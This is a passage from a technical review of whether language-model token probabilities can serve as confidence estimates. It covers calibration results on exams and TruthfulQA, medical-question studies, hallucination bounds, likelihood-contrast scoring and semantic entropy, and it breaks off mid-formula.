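The largest models were well calibrated on most of these tests. Calibration generally improved with model size, and improved further when the prompt included five solved examples. Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable link between a model's accuracy on a BIG Bench task and its calibration on that task. Large models were well calibrated even on LogiQA, a set of logic problems that were hard for them, and on TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit popular misconceptions. The TruthfulQA result matters most for this view, because on those questions one would expect the probability of a text to differ from the probability that it is true.

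Kadavath and colleagues thought that the model had to see the lettered options before choosing, because otherwise "Washington" and longer versions of the name would split the probability. With the options listed, the model can choose George Washington only by writing "B". Each letter is also a single token, so the length of an answer no longer affects its probability.

When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each MMLU question with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply, and the probability of that option no longer matched how often it was right. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely, and showing the model 20 solved examples did not help. Their explanation is that a model can choose among four concrete options by comparing them, but "none of the above" requires it to judge whether each one is correct by itself. So the probability of an option's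 letter seems to measure how that option compares with the others. If all four options are wrong, their probabilities, once rescaled, still add up to 1, and one of them may well be high.

More recent base models give similar results. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six of them on MMLU, counting the probabilities of all four answer letters, and found ECEs between 0.040 and 0.103. The larger model had a slightly lower ECE than the smaller one in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families, but in the Gemma 3 family the ECE rose from 0.062 with 4 billion parameters to 0.103 with 27 billion. The post-trained version of every model was worse calibrated than its base version.

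### Medical exam questions

Most people use post-trained models. The argument from the loss does not directly apply to these models, but their letter probabilities can still be useful. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) tested nine models released in 2024 or earlier on 2,522 questions from the United States medical licensing exam. They asked each model for the letter of the correct answer and for its confidence from 0 to 100, and compared that stated confidence with the letter's unrescaled probability. The last two columns of the table split the answers at the letter probability that best separated right from wrong.

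| Model | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of letter probability | Right above the threshold | Right below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 98% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 94% | 57% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.56 | 0.76 | 85% | 47% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 0.57 | 0.76 | 84% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.60 | 0.74 | 78% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.73 | 78% | 45% |
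| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 82% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 73% | 45% |

The letter probability ranked answers much better than stated confidence did for every model. For GPT-3.5 and Phi-3-Mini, stated confidence was barely better than chance. The results changed little when Bentegeac and colleagues varied the prompt, and the letter probability also did better on exam questions from China, Taiwan, France and India. They appear to have chosen each threshold on the same questions they used to test it, so the last two columns probably overstate the method's performance somewhat.

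The numbers were much less accurate as probabilities. All nine models tended to be overconfident, especially the small ones, and GPT-4's median letter probability was 100%. The best thresholds were correspondingly high, at 91% or above for every model. A doctor could have used the letter probabilities to decide which answers to look up, but could not have read 90% as a nine-in-ten chance that an answer was right.

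*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) found the same pattern in models built to choose among options. The probability that Microsoft-Decision-1 gave to its chosen answers had an AUROC of 0.811 and an ECE of 0.331. But other comparisons of token probabilities with stated confidence have found the opposite. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* shows that the method of comparison can change which of the two looks better, even for the same answers.

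### A score that costs nothing

Even people who doubt the theory have a practical reason to use token probabilities. Where the provider returns them, they require almost no computation beyond generating the answer. By contrast, asking the model whether its answer is true, a method called P(True), takes a second query, and measuring how much its answers agree takes several more.

The extra queries don't always produce a better score. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tested three post-trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of two trivia datasets. A score taken from the first token of one answer had the highest AUROC in five of the six combinations of model and dataset, and came within 0.002 of the best in the sixth. The other methods tested included some that sample several answers and count how many agree. The first-token score's advantage was smaller on TriviaQA,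 where answers are longer and their wording varies more.

Token probabilities are also continuous. In the medical study, stated confidence came in multiples of five and almost never fell below 80, and GPT-3.5's median was 100. A hospital with time to check only the most doubtful tenth of the answers could not identify them if most were marked 100. The probabilities of the answer letters seldom tie exactly, so the hospital could check the answers with the lowest probabilities first.

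Developers now build products that read token probabilities as confidence. Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, takes a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option without writing any text. Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Releasing the Inner Jev*, nearly matched Jev's performance with Gemma 4 31B, an open post-trained model. They labelled the options with letters and read the probabilities of those letters in a single pass. On a test that gives equal weight to accuracy and calibration, Gemma scored 79.6 and Jev 80.1. Gemma's raw probabilities were overconfident, so Geuter and colleagues corrected them by raising the temperature.

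### What the view needs in order to hold

A token's probability can equal the chance that an answer is right only if the token is the whole answer. Even a short fixed sentence around the answer letter makes the measure somewhat less accurate. When Bentegeac and colleagues scored the model's whole reply by its perplexity, the AUROC for Llama 3.1 70B fell from 0.84 to 0.77, because most tokens in the reply had nothing to do with medicine.

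The question also has to resemble something common enough in the training text. The argument from the loss applies to the text as a whole, and a model can be calibrated overall while being overconfident about chemistry and equally underconfident about history. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that they have to assume the loss is also near a minimum on each set of test questions, which they consider plausible if the set is a reasonably large part of the training distribution. The assumption is less plausible for a rare kind of question. If one training token in a million answers such a question, lowering the model's probability from 0.9 to the correct 0.7 on all of those tokens reduces the average loss by only about 0.00000015 nats, so training puts little pressure on the model to make the correction.

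Token probabilities are less useful as confidence measures when the format or language is unfamiliar to the model. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, had to leave the base version of Gemma 3 27B out of a multiple-choice test because none of the answer letters was among its 20 most likely tokens. Phi-3-Mini's letter probabilities had an AUROC of 0.71 on the American medical questions but only 0.56 on those from mainland China, and Bentegeac and colleagues suspect that the small models had seen too little Chinese. Müller and colleagues also found much higher ECEs on harder questions, in mathematics and graduate-level science, than on MMLU, which mostly tests recall. A model that must give the letter at once cannot work through several steps, and its training text may contain too few similar problems for it to learn how often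 it gets them wrong.

Finally, the training text has to give the right answer most of the time. Exam questions are likely to meet this condition, because people who publish an answer key have usually checked it. But if most documents containing a particular question give the same wrong option as the answer, a model that predicts those documents well will assign that option the highest probability.

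## The case that token probabilities measure plausible text, not truth

Critics of logprobs as a measure of confidence base their argument on mistakes that most documents share. They can accept that pretraining makes a model's probabilities accurate estimates of how often a continuation appears in text, but argue that this frequency may have little to do with whether the continuation is true.

### What a perfect predictor learns

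Pretraining fits a model of p(text | context), the probability that a piece of text follows the text so far. Suppose that 70% of the passages on some question repeat a misconception and 30% give the correct answer. A perfect predictor gives the misconception a probability of 0.7. This is perfectly calibrated as a forecast of the next words, because the misconception comes next in 70 of every 100 such passages. But 0.7 is far too high as a measure of confidence in the claim, because the claim is false.

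Further training would not correct this, because the better a model does at its training task, the closer it comes to giving the misconception a probability of 0.7. The perfect predictor's average loss on these passages is 0.611 nats. A model that reversed the probabilities, with 0.7 on the correct answer and 0.3 on the misconception, would average 0.950, and one that put 0.99 on the correct answer would average 3.23.

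This is consistent with the good calibration of base models on exam questions, where published answers rarely disagree. When a model gives an answer letter a probability of 0.7 on such questions, that probability mostly reflects how well the model has learned the subject, and the model can be right on about 70% of them. When the training documents disagree, a probability of 0.7 reflects the split between their answers, and nothing in training makes the majority answer right 70% of the time.

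The probability also depends on the context. If a misconception appeared in 70% of forum posts on a question but only 5% of textbooks, a good predictor would give it a high probability when the prompt resembles a forum post and a low one when it resembles a textbook. The textbook figure is more useful, but it is still a frequency in text.

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that predicting text and generating it have different requirements, even when the same model does both. Their example is a sentence about a named woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. "Sandwich" is a good suggestion for a phone keyboard to make after "tuna". But a model that generates whole sentences like this one will almost always write something false, however natural each word is.

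### Errors and fiction in the training text

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested whether models repeat falsehoods from their training text. They call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it has a high likelihood on the training distribution. They distinguish these from errors caused by a failure to learn, such as GPT-3's answer of 14,812 for 1,241 × 123 (the correct product is 152,643). A model that predicted text better would make fewer errors like this one, but it should produce more imitative falsehoods.

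Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions, on subjects from health and law to conspiracies, that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. They tested four families of models on these questions. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person. The largest models in each family were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Fiction caused errors too. GPT-3 answered that all artificial intelligences currently follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from Isaac Asimov's stories.

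A second version of the test uses logprobs directly. Lin and colleagues computed the likelihood of each true and false reference answer separately, given the question, and measured the true answers' share of the total. No model did significantly better than guessing, and larger models did worse than smaller ones.

The questions were deliberately hard. Lin and colleagues discarded those that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which left 437, and then used that experience to write 380 more. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about performance on ordinary questions. The trend with size is harder to dismiss, because it also appeared in other model families and larger models did better on control questions with the same form but no misconception.

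That trend no longer holds. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) reports that the most generally capable models often get the highest scores, and that scores seem to rise with size even among base models. The test format has also changed. Evaluators now usually show the model all the options and ask it to pick one, as *Scaling Language Models* (2021) did with DeepMind's Gopher. Larger models have done better in this format, and the large base models that Kadavath and colleagues tested this way in 2022 were well calibrated on the same questions.

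A likely reason is that the options change the context. A question with a list of lettered answers looks like an exam, and documents that look like exams mostly give correct answers. Gopher's prompt also described the answers as those of "a highly knowledgeable and intelligent AI". Another possible explanation is that several wrong options were paraphrases of each other, so a model could score well by choosing the odd one out. Evans and colleagues checked this with a new version that offers one true and one false answer. Nearly all models did better on it than on the old version, and scores on the two versions were highly correlated, so choosing the odd one out probably explains little.

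Misconceptions still affect base models. Evans and colleagues found that base models score substantially below chat models of the same general ability, which suggests that post-training removes some of the falsehoods that remain after pretraining.

### Plausible sentences and true ones

Even on questions that attract no popular misconceptions, a sentence's probability depends on things unrelated to its truth, such as its length, its rare words and the number of other ways to word the same claim. Reporting bias also affects probability, because people write down what is new or unusual more readily than what everybody knows.

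In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) removed most of these effects by comparing sentences that differ as little as possible. "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny" contain the same words, so word frequency and length cannot explain a difference in their logprobs. Kauf and colleagues summed each sentence's token logprobs and counted how often the more plausible sentence in a pair scored higher. They tested three open 7-billion-parameter models, each in a base and a post-trained version. The table gives the range over the six models and the result of the same comparison with people's ratings.

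| Less plausible sentence | What is wrong with it | Accuracy of logprobs | Accuracy of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laptop bought the teacher | The event is impossible | 93–97% | 100% |
| The actor won the battle | Actors more often win awards | 91–93% | 99% |
| The boy tutored the nanny | The roles are the unlikely way round | 71–82% | 95% |

Asking the models directly which sentence was more plausible worked less well. Two of the three model families did no better than chance with any of the prompts. The post-trained version of Mistral, the third family, scored 84% on the reversed roles with one prompt, compared with 73% from its logprobs, but fell to chance with another.

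Logprobs are a good measure of plausibility, but plausibility differs from truth. A sentence is plausible if it describes the kind of thing that happens, even if that thing didn't happen. "The actor won the award" is plausible for nearly any actor and award, but false for most of them. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is also plausible but false. Implausible statements can be true as well, since some boy has surely tutored a nanny. A plausibility score will catch "The laptop bought the teacher", but the false statements that mislead users are mostly believable.

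Kauf and colleagues also found that an implausible word affects a model's predictions for the rest of the sentence. "The girl had a little beak" is odd unless an earlier sentence mentions that she dressed up as a canary. In 90–99% of the 100 items, depending on the model, the key word (here "beak") was more probable after the explanatory sentence than after an irrelevant one. The whole sentence was more probable in only 76–84% of items. Once "beak" is part of the text, the model adjusts to it, and "a bright yellow tail" becomes a natural continuation even where the beak made no sense. Similarly, a false answer may have a low probability at the token where the mistake enters and high probabilities at the tokens that follow from it. That would be another reason why averages over a whole answer miss errors.

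### Coins, dice and marbles

Researchers know the correct probabilities of chance events, so they can compare a model's token probabilities with them. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat to perform tasks such as flipping a coin, rolling a die or picking a card, and to reply only with the result. They ran each of ten prompts five times unchanged and five times with a phrase such as "fair" or "uniformly at random" added. The table shows the average probability of the reply for five of the prompts with the phrase added.

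| Request | Correct probability | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.500 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Throw rock, paper or scissors | 0.333 | 0.50 | 0.978 |
| Roll a six-sided die | 0.167 | 0.924 | 0.593 |
| Spin an American roulette wheel | 0.026 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Pick a playing card | 0.019 | 0.13 | 0.994 |

Every reply was a possible outcome of the coin flip or die roll, but both models gave "heads" and "4" every time. Adding the word "fair" to the die prompt moved DeepSeek-Chat further from one in six, from 0.30 to 0.593. Toney-Wails and Wails found that both models could state the correct odds in their explanations, even though their token probabilities did not reflect those odds.

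When asked to roll a die, GPT-4.1 has a 0.924 chance of writing "4", but that probability does not measure whether "4" is an acceptable reply. All six numbers are equally acceptable, so if token probabilities measured acceptability, each would need a probability of 1. This is impossible because the six probabilities together cannot exceed 1.

In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) tested models on prompts that state the odds. In one example, a bag holds 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and someone draws one at random. The probability of red is 50.2%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%. They ran about 200,000 such problems on twelve models, involving marbles, other random choices such as which tree lightning strikes, and numbers drawn from a range. On problems with two options, a rule that always gives 70% to the more numerous one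 came closer to the correct probabilities than any of the models.

Irrelevant details of the wording changed the results. GPT-4o mini tended to favour the more numerous colour when the prompt listed white first, but when white came second, it tended to favour the first colour listed, regardless of the numbers. In all eight base models, calibration also tended to be worst on the marble problems whose two numbers differed most in how often they appear in web text, with correlations from 0.55 to 0.71. Text frequency therefore seems to directly affect a probability that should depend only on arithmetic.

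The extreme figures are weaker evidence about pretraining because they come from post-trained models. On the marble problems, the base models put only 30% to 54% of their probability on the two colours combined, since a sentence about marbles can continue in many other ways. Lovering and colleagues attribute much of the excess certainty to instruction tuning. Either way, users can't treat the probability of a token in a statement about risk or chance as an estimate of that risk.

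### Facts that appear once or never

Training only on true text would not remove every error. Kalai and Vempala prove that a calibrated model must still produce some false statements even if its training documents contain none. Their result covers arbitrary facts, which cannot be worked out from other facts, such as what someone ate for lunch or a stranger's birthday.

The proof uses an old method of estimating how much a sample has missed, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Suppose that a training set contains many statements of birthdays, and that 20% of them concern a person whose birthday appears only once. A statement removed at random then has a 20% chance of being the only one that gives that person's birthday. By the same reasoning, a new birthday statement has about a 20% chance of concerning a person whose birthday was never in the data. The share of facts that appear once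 therefore gives an estimate of how often unseen facts will come up, even though the model may well have memorised those that appear once.

A calibrated model has to produce new birthday statements about as often as they occur in real text, so roughly 20% of its birthday statements will be ones it never saw. It has no way of telling which of the 365 dates is right for each person, and nearly all of these statements will be false. In Kalai and Vempala's simplest version, with a probability of at least 99% over the choice of training set,

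error rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × F / H − 7 / √n

Here M is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by n, the number of training documents. F is the number of true facts of the relevant kind, and H is the number of plausible falsehoods. For many kinds of fact, such as what someone ate for lunch, F / H is tiny because plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber true facts. Miscalibration is the gap between how often the model produces pieces of information and how often they occur in real text. The theorem also assumes that no unseen statement is far more likely than the others.

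Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". With s as the share of training examples whose question appears only once with a real answer, E as the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, N as the number of examples, and δ as the miscalibration from their rescaling argument,

error rate ≥ s − 2 / E − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

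For birthdays, E is 364. If s is 20% and there are 100 million examples, the middle terms subtract about two percentage points, which leaves an error rate of at least 18% minus δ. The bound is nearly the best possible, because Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated method whose error rate is barely above s.

The theorem does not explain errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or errors about facts that appear many times in the training data. Kalai and Vempala note that the titles of published articles usually appear in several places, so invented references must have some other cause.

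A model can also avoid the bound by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that looks up answers in a fixed database, does sums with a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else, so it never invents a birthday. But writers rarely mention in ordinary documents that they don't know a date, so a system that does so constantly predicts those documents poorly, and its δ is large. For arbitrary facts, then, a model cannot be fully calibrated to text and also fully avoid errors.

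But the theorem is a weaker argument against using logprobs as confidence measures than it may seem. A calibrated model that has never seen a person's birthday should spread its probability over the calendar, giving each date about 0.003. Whatever date it writes will then have a very low logprob, which correctly indicates that the answer is unreliable. DeepSeek-V3, asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, gave three different wrong dates, as one would expect if its probability were spread out. The theorem shows that good prediction leads to false statements, but not that those statements get high logprobs. Popular misconceptions are much more dangerous in that respect, because a model can give them high logprobs.

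### Separating truth from wording

If a sentence's probability reflects both its truth and its wording, it may be possible to subtract the effect of the wording. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, tried this on 48,680 true and false statements about animals, chemical elements, cities, companies, inventions and scientific facts. Each statement exists in eight languages, including English, German, Hindi and Thai. They supplied each statement to twelve recent open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, in base and post-trained versions, and read off the probabilities of its tokens.

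Plain likelihood did poorly. Negative log-likelihood, the sum of the logprobs with the sign reversed, had a mean AUROC of 0.64, with lower values treated as higher confidence. A related score, maximum sequence probability, had 0.57, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The remedy comes from Bayes' rule. For a statement y, the odds that it is factual are

P(factual | y) / P(non-factual | y) = [p(y | factual) / p(y | non-factual)] × [P(factual) / P(non-factual)]

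and taking logarithms turns the ratio of likelihoods into a difference:

log p(y | factual) − log p(y | non-factual)

The log odds that a statement is true equal the log-likelihood ratio plus the log prior odds, which are zero if half of all statements are true. Nobody knows the true likelihoods, so Srey and colleagues replaced them with the model's. They put an introduction such as "The following statement is factually true:" before the statement and added up the statement's logprobs, did the same with "factually false", and subtracted the second sum from the first. The score is log q(y | factual) − log q(y | non-factual), where q is the model's probability and y is the statement. If rare words lower the statement's log-probability by 20 nats after either introduction, the subtraction removes their effect.

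The invented figures below show the effect.

| Statement | Tokens | Logprob after "true" | Logprob after "false" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, in rare words | 10 | −30 | −33 | 3 |
| False, in common words | 5 | −12 | −11 | −1 |

The false statement has a much higher log-likelihood than the true one, −12 against −30, but ranking the statements by their differences puts the true one first. To get a number between 0 and 1, Srey and colleagues divide each statement's difference by its number of tokens, average the result over five wordings of the introduction, and apply the function 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). With one wording, the true statement gets 0.57 and the false one gets 0.45.

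On the real statements, the contrast had a mean AUROC of 0.69. A normalised form of P(True), which compares the probabilities of "True" and "False", did equally well.

| Score | English | German | Hindi | Thai | Mean of eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum sequence probability | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Normalised P(True) | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
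| Likelihood contrast | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

The gain comes from subtracting one likelihood from the other. Alone, the likelihood after the "true" introduction had an AUROC of 0.63, and the likelihood after the "false" introduction had 0.60. True statements apparently tend to be more probable text even after the "false" introduction, so the two likelihoods mostly measure the same thing. Dividing by length and averaging over wordings made little difference to the ranking.

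The averages combine opposite results from two kinds of model. Normalised P(True) scored higher than the contrast in base models given plain text (0.78 to 0.74), but lower in post-trained models given their usual chat format (0.55 to 0.65).

Srey and colleagues also explain why the subtraction should help calibration. Each of the model's two log-likelihoods differs from the true one by some error. If the errors have the same average and the same standard deviation σ, if their correlation is ρ, and if the prior odds are right, then

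calibration error ≤ σ√(1 − ρ) / (2√2)

With σ = 1, the limit is 0.35 if the errors are uncorrelated and 0.11 if their correlation is 0.9. The correlation in practice is unknown, but it is plausibly high because the same model scores the same words both times.

The contrast had the lowest mean ECE of the methods tested, at 0.115, but this overstates how well it performed. Maximum sequence probability had a lower ECE in six of the eight languages. The contrast had the lowest mean because of Hindi and Thai, where its ECE was about 0.06 even though its scores barely separated true statements from false ones. Those scores were all close to 0.5, and half of the statements were true. The contrast's mean Brier score of 0.24 was barely better than that of a constant 0.5. Its calibration also depends on knowing what share of the statements are true. When Srey and colleagues changed the share of false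 statements to 10% or 90% without adjusting the prior odds, the ECE rose to about 0.4. Correcting the odds lowered it to as little as 0.04 and did not change the AUROC.

A further experiment gives better evidence that the truth-related part of a likelihood can be separated from the rest. Srey and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter base model so that its contrast for each Hindi statement matched its contrast for the English translation, without telling it which statements were true. The AUROC on new Hindi statements rose from 0.57 to 0.71, compared with 0.88 in English. Training the model to match both full English likelihoods, which include wording effects, left the AUROC at 0.57. In German, matching the contrast raised the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.87, while matching the full likelihoods lowered it to 0.76.

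Likelihoods therefore carry information about truth, quite a lot of it in English, but mixed with much else. The statements tested were short and each gave a single fact, and the largest model was small by 2026 standards, so the proportions may differ for long answers or stronger models. Subtraction of this kind also can't be expected to remove the effect of common misconceptions. People write introductions like "The following statement is factually true:" before whatever they believe, so a misconception that most writers sincerely hold should be more probable after that introduction than after its opposite. The contrast would then count in the misconception's favour.

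## The case for adding up probability over meanings

Adding up the probabilities of all the answers that mean the same thing is a more direct way to remove the effect of wording than subtracting one likelihood from another. Suppose a model has only four possible answers when asked for the capital of Australia.

| Answer | Probability of the answer | Probability of its meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.35 | 0.35 |
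| Canberra | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| It's Canberra | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| The capital is Canberra | 0.15 | 0.65 |

The model names the right city 65% of the time, even though its most likely string is wrong. "Canberra" has a sequence likelihood of only 0.30 because two other correct answers, worded differently, have a combined likelihood of 0.35. If probability is added up over meanings, 0.65 is the number to compare with accuracy, since a user wants to know the city, however it is phrased.

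### Surface form competition

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. A surface form is a particular string of words, and all the strings that express one idea compete for probability. They studied multiple-choice tests in which the prompt includes the question but not the options. Software computes the likelihood of each option after the question and picks the highest. One question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible choice, but a model gives far more probability to "bathtub", which is not an option. "Whirlpool bath" may then get less probability than "puddle".

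A correction called domain-conditional pointwise mutual information compares each option's probability after the question with its probability after a generic prompt such as "the answer is:".

score(y) = log p(y | question) − log p(y | generic prompt)

Suppose the probability of "whirlpool bath" is 0.00001 after the generic prompt and 0.002 after the question, while that of "puddle" rises from 0.0002 to 0.004. "Puddle" is more probable after the question, but the question makes it only 20 times as likely, compared with 200 times for "whirlpool bath", so the correction ranks "whirlpool bath" higher.

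Holtzman and colleagues tested this correction on 16 test sets with eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. It had the best or tied-best accuracy on 62.5% to 87% of the sets, depending on the model. With the largest GPT-3, it raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, which has elementary science questions, from 33% to 58%. It lowered accuracy on ARC Easy, which also has school science questions, from 73.5% to 63%. The right answers in ARC Easy are often stock phrases, and the correction lowers the scores of common phrases.

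To test whether competition was the cause, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the order of the sentences. "The bar closed because it was 3 AM" became "It was 3 AM so the bar closed", so the model scored the same string after each possible reason. In the original order, "it was 3 AM" had a logprob of about −16 and the equally good "it was 3:30AM" about −20. After the reversal, the shared string scored about −12 with either reason. But plain likelihood became more accurate in only four of the eight models. In the largest model, its accuracy fell from 85% to 84%, well below the 89% that the correction had reached on the original sentences. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to the less natural wording of the reversed sentences, but the correction may also have helped for reasons unrelated to competition.

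Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out how much harm competition can do. Synonyms of the options can hold at most the probability left over by the options themselves. If "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 is left. Giving all of it to "puddle" would raise "puddle" to 0.45, still below 0.55, so competition cannot have changed the choice. In the Australian example, with "Sydney" and "Canberra" as the options, 0.35 is left over and the gap between them is only 0.05, so competition could have changed the choice.

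Showing the model the options is a simple way to reduce competition. When Wiegreffe and colleagues listed the options with letters and added one solved example, nearly all the probability went to the options in all six models they tested. If competition had been holding accuracy back, accuracy should have risen too. It did for two models trained to follow instructions. For two base models, OPT 30B and a small GPT-3, accuracy tended to fall as the options gained probability, with a rank correlation of −0.84 on MMLU. Holtzman and colleagues' correction always helped when the prompt left out the options, but it generally made the strongest models worse when the prompt listed them.

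Wiegreffe and colleagues also point out that the correction introduces its own competition, because an option that answers many questions is common after the generic prompt and so gets a lower score on every one of them. The ideal method would add up the probabilities of all the synonyms of each option, but nobody can list them all. Their reply therefore counts against one remedy and against the assumption that more probability on the options means better answers. It doesn't solve the problem for open-ended questions, where there are no options to show and the model can word its answer in many ways.

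### Semantic entropy

Sampling avoids the need for a list of wordings, because the common ones appear in the samples. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) used sampling in *Semantic Uncertainty* to measure how widely a model's answers spread over different meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) refined the method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The method works as follows.

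1. Sample several answers to the same question. Both papers settled on ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A second model judges whether one answer, read together with the question, implies another, and whether the second implies the first. If both hold, the two answers go into the same group.
3. Give each group a probability, either by adding up the probabilities of its answers and rescaling the totals to sum to 1, or by counting what share of the samples it holds.
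4. Compute the entropy of the groups, −Σ p(c) ln p(c), where p(c) is the probability of group c.

Two answers go into the same group only if each implies the other, because a longer answer can contain more information than a shorter one. "It's Canberra, which was founded in 1913" implies "It's Canberra", but the shorter answer doesn't imply the longer one, so they go into separate groups. In the Australian example, the entropy is 1.34 nats over the four strings and 0.65 over the two meanings. If a model put all its probability on one city and varied only the phrasing, its semantic entropy would be 0.

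Counting the samples that share a meaning requires no logprobs, so it works with commercial models that do not return them. Farquhar and colleagues found that it did about as well as adding up probabilities. This is expected, because a model sampled at temperature 1 produces each answer with a probability equal to its sequence likelihood, so the share of samples with a given meaning estimates that meaning's total probability.

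The formula took some time to settle. Kuhn and colleagues averaged −ln p(c) over the groups they found, which gives a rare meaning as much weight as a common one. The result in the Australian example is 0.74 instead of 0.65. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) argued that semantic entropy lacked a proper theoretical basis, and derived it from the standard treatment of uncertainty in classifiers.

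Early results were good for their time. Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, a family of base models, with up to 30 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, the largest model gave an average of 3.9 different meanings in ten answers when it was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. Simply counting the meanings gave 0.79 and 0.66.

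Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions, using six chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters that have long since been replaced. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for ordinary entropy, which treats every wording as a different answer.

Grouping errors can make a correct answer look uncertain. One model, asked when a British satellite broadcaster launched its digital service, sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998", and the method put these into separate groups. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 grouping decisions by hand and found that their judge was right in 93% of cases on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA.

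The main drawback is the extra computation. Ten samples take roughly ten times as much as one answer. Grouping them can require up to 45 comparisons, each in both directions, though usually far fewer, because a new answer only has to be compared with one member of each group. Long texts take even more computation. To check biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues used software to split each one into single claims and write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then gave three new answers to every question.

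### From entropy to a confidence

Semantic entropy can rank answers, but a value such as 0.65 nats is not a probability, so it can't be checked for calibration. Kuhn and colleagues thought measuring calibration was impractical for free text because it would require the total probability of every wording of the correct answer. Nakkiran and colleagues estimate that total by drawing more samples.

Their framework starts from a collapsing function B, which takes a question and a piece of text and returns one of a fixed set of classes. If B sorts answers by meaning, it puts "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" into one class. The probability of class k is then

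π(k) = Σ p(z | x), summed over all texts z for which B(x, z) = k

where x is the question. The semantic confidence is the largest of these probabilities. The model counts as right on a question if its most probable class is also the class of the reference answer. It is calibrated over meanings if its semantic confidence matches how often it is right.

Nakkiran and colleagues estimate π by sampling 50 answers at temperature 1. A program usually extracts the final number from mathematics answers. For other subjects, a language model reduces each answer to a short standard form and judges which forms agree, so that "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle" count as the same answer. If the true share of the top meaning is 0.65, an estimate from 50 samples is typically off by about 0.07, compared with about 0.15 from 10 samples.

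The estimate runs slightly high when answers are very scattered. If a model spreads its probability evenly over a stranger's 365 possible birthdays, 50 samples will almost always include some date at least twice. The estimated confidence is then at least 0.04, although the true figure is 0.003.

### Why pretraining might calibrate meanings

The argument is similar to Kalai and colleagues' rescaling argument, but it rescales all the answers that share the most probable meaning. If the model is 70% confident on some questions but right on only 60% of them, the best adjustment is to multiply the probabilities of those answers by 0.64 and renormalize. This lowers the confidence to 60% and reduces the loss by 0.023 nats per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no such reweighting would reduce its loss, even one that uses a different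 factor at each level of confidence. The theorem holds for any collapsing function, including ones unrelated to meaning.

Training will not necessarily find the reweighting. An image classifier's confidence in each category is easy to adjust because the classifier outputs it directly, whereas a language model outputs one token at a time and never explicitly computes its confidence in a meaning. To make the meaning "Canberra" less likely, the model has to change the probabilities of its first tokens, before it has written anything about a city.

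Suppose the model should halve the weight of every answer that means Canberra. The opening tokens "Canberra" and "It" need half their former weight, and "Sydney" needs no change. If half of the answers that begin with "The" end up naming Sydney, "The" should lose only a quarter of its weight. In general, each token's weight should change by the factor

1 + (s − 1) × g

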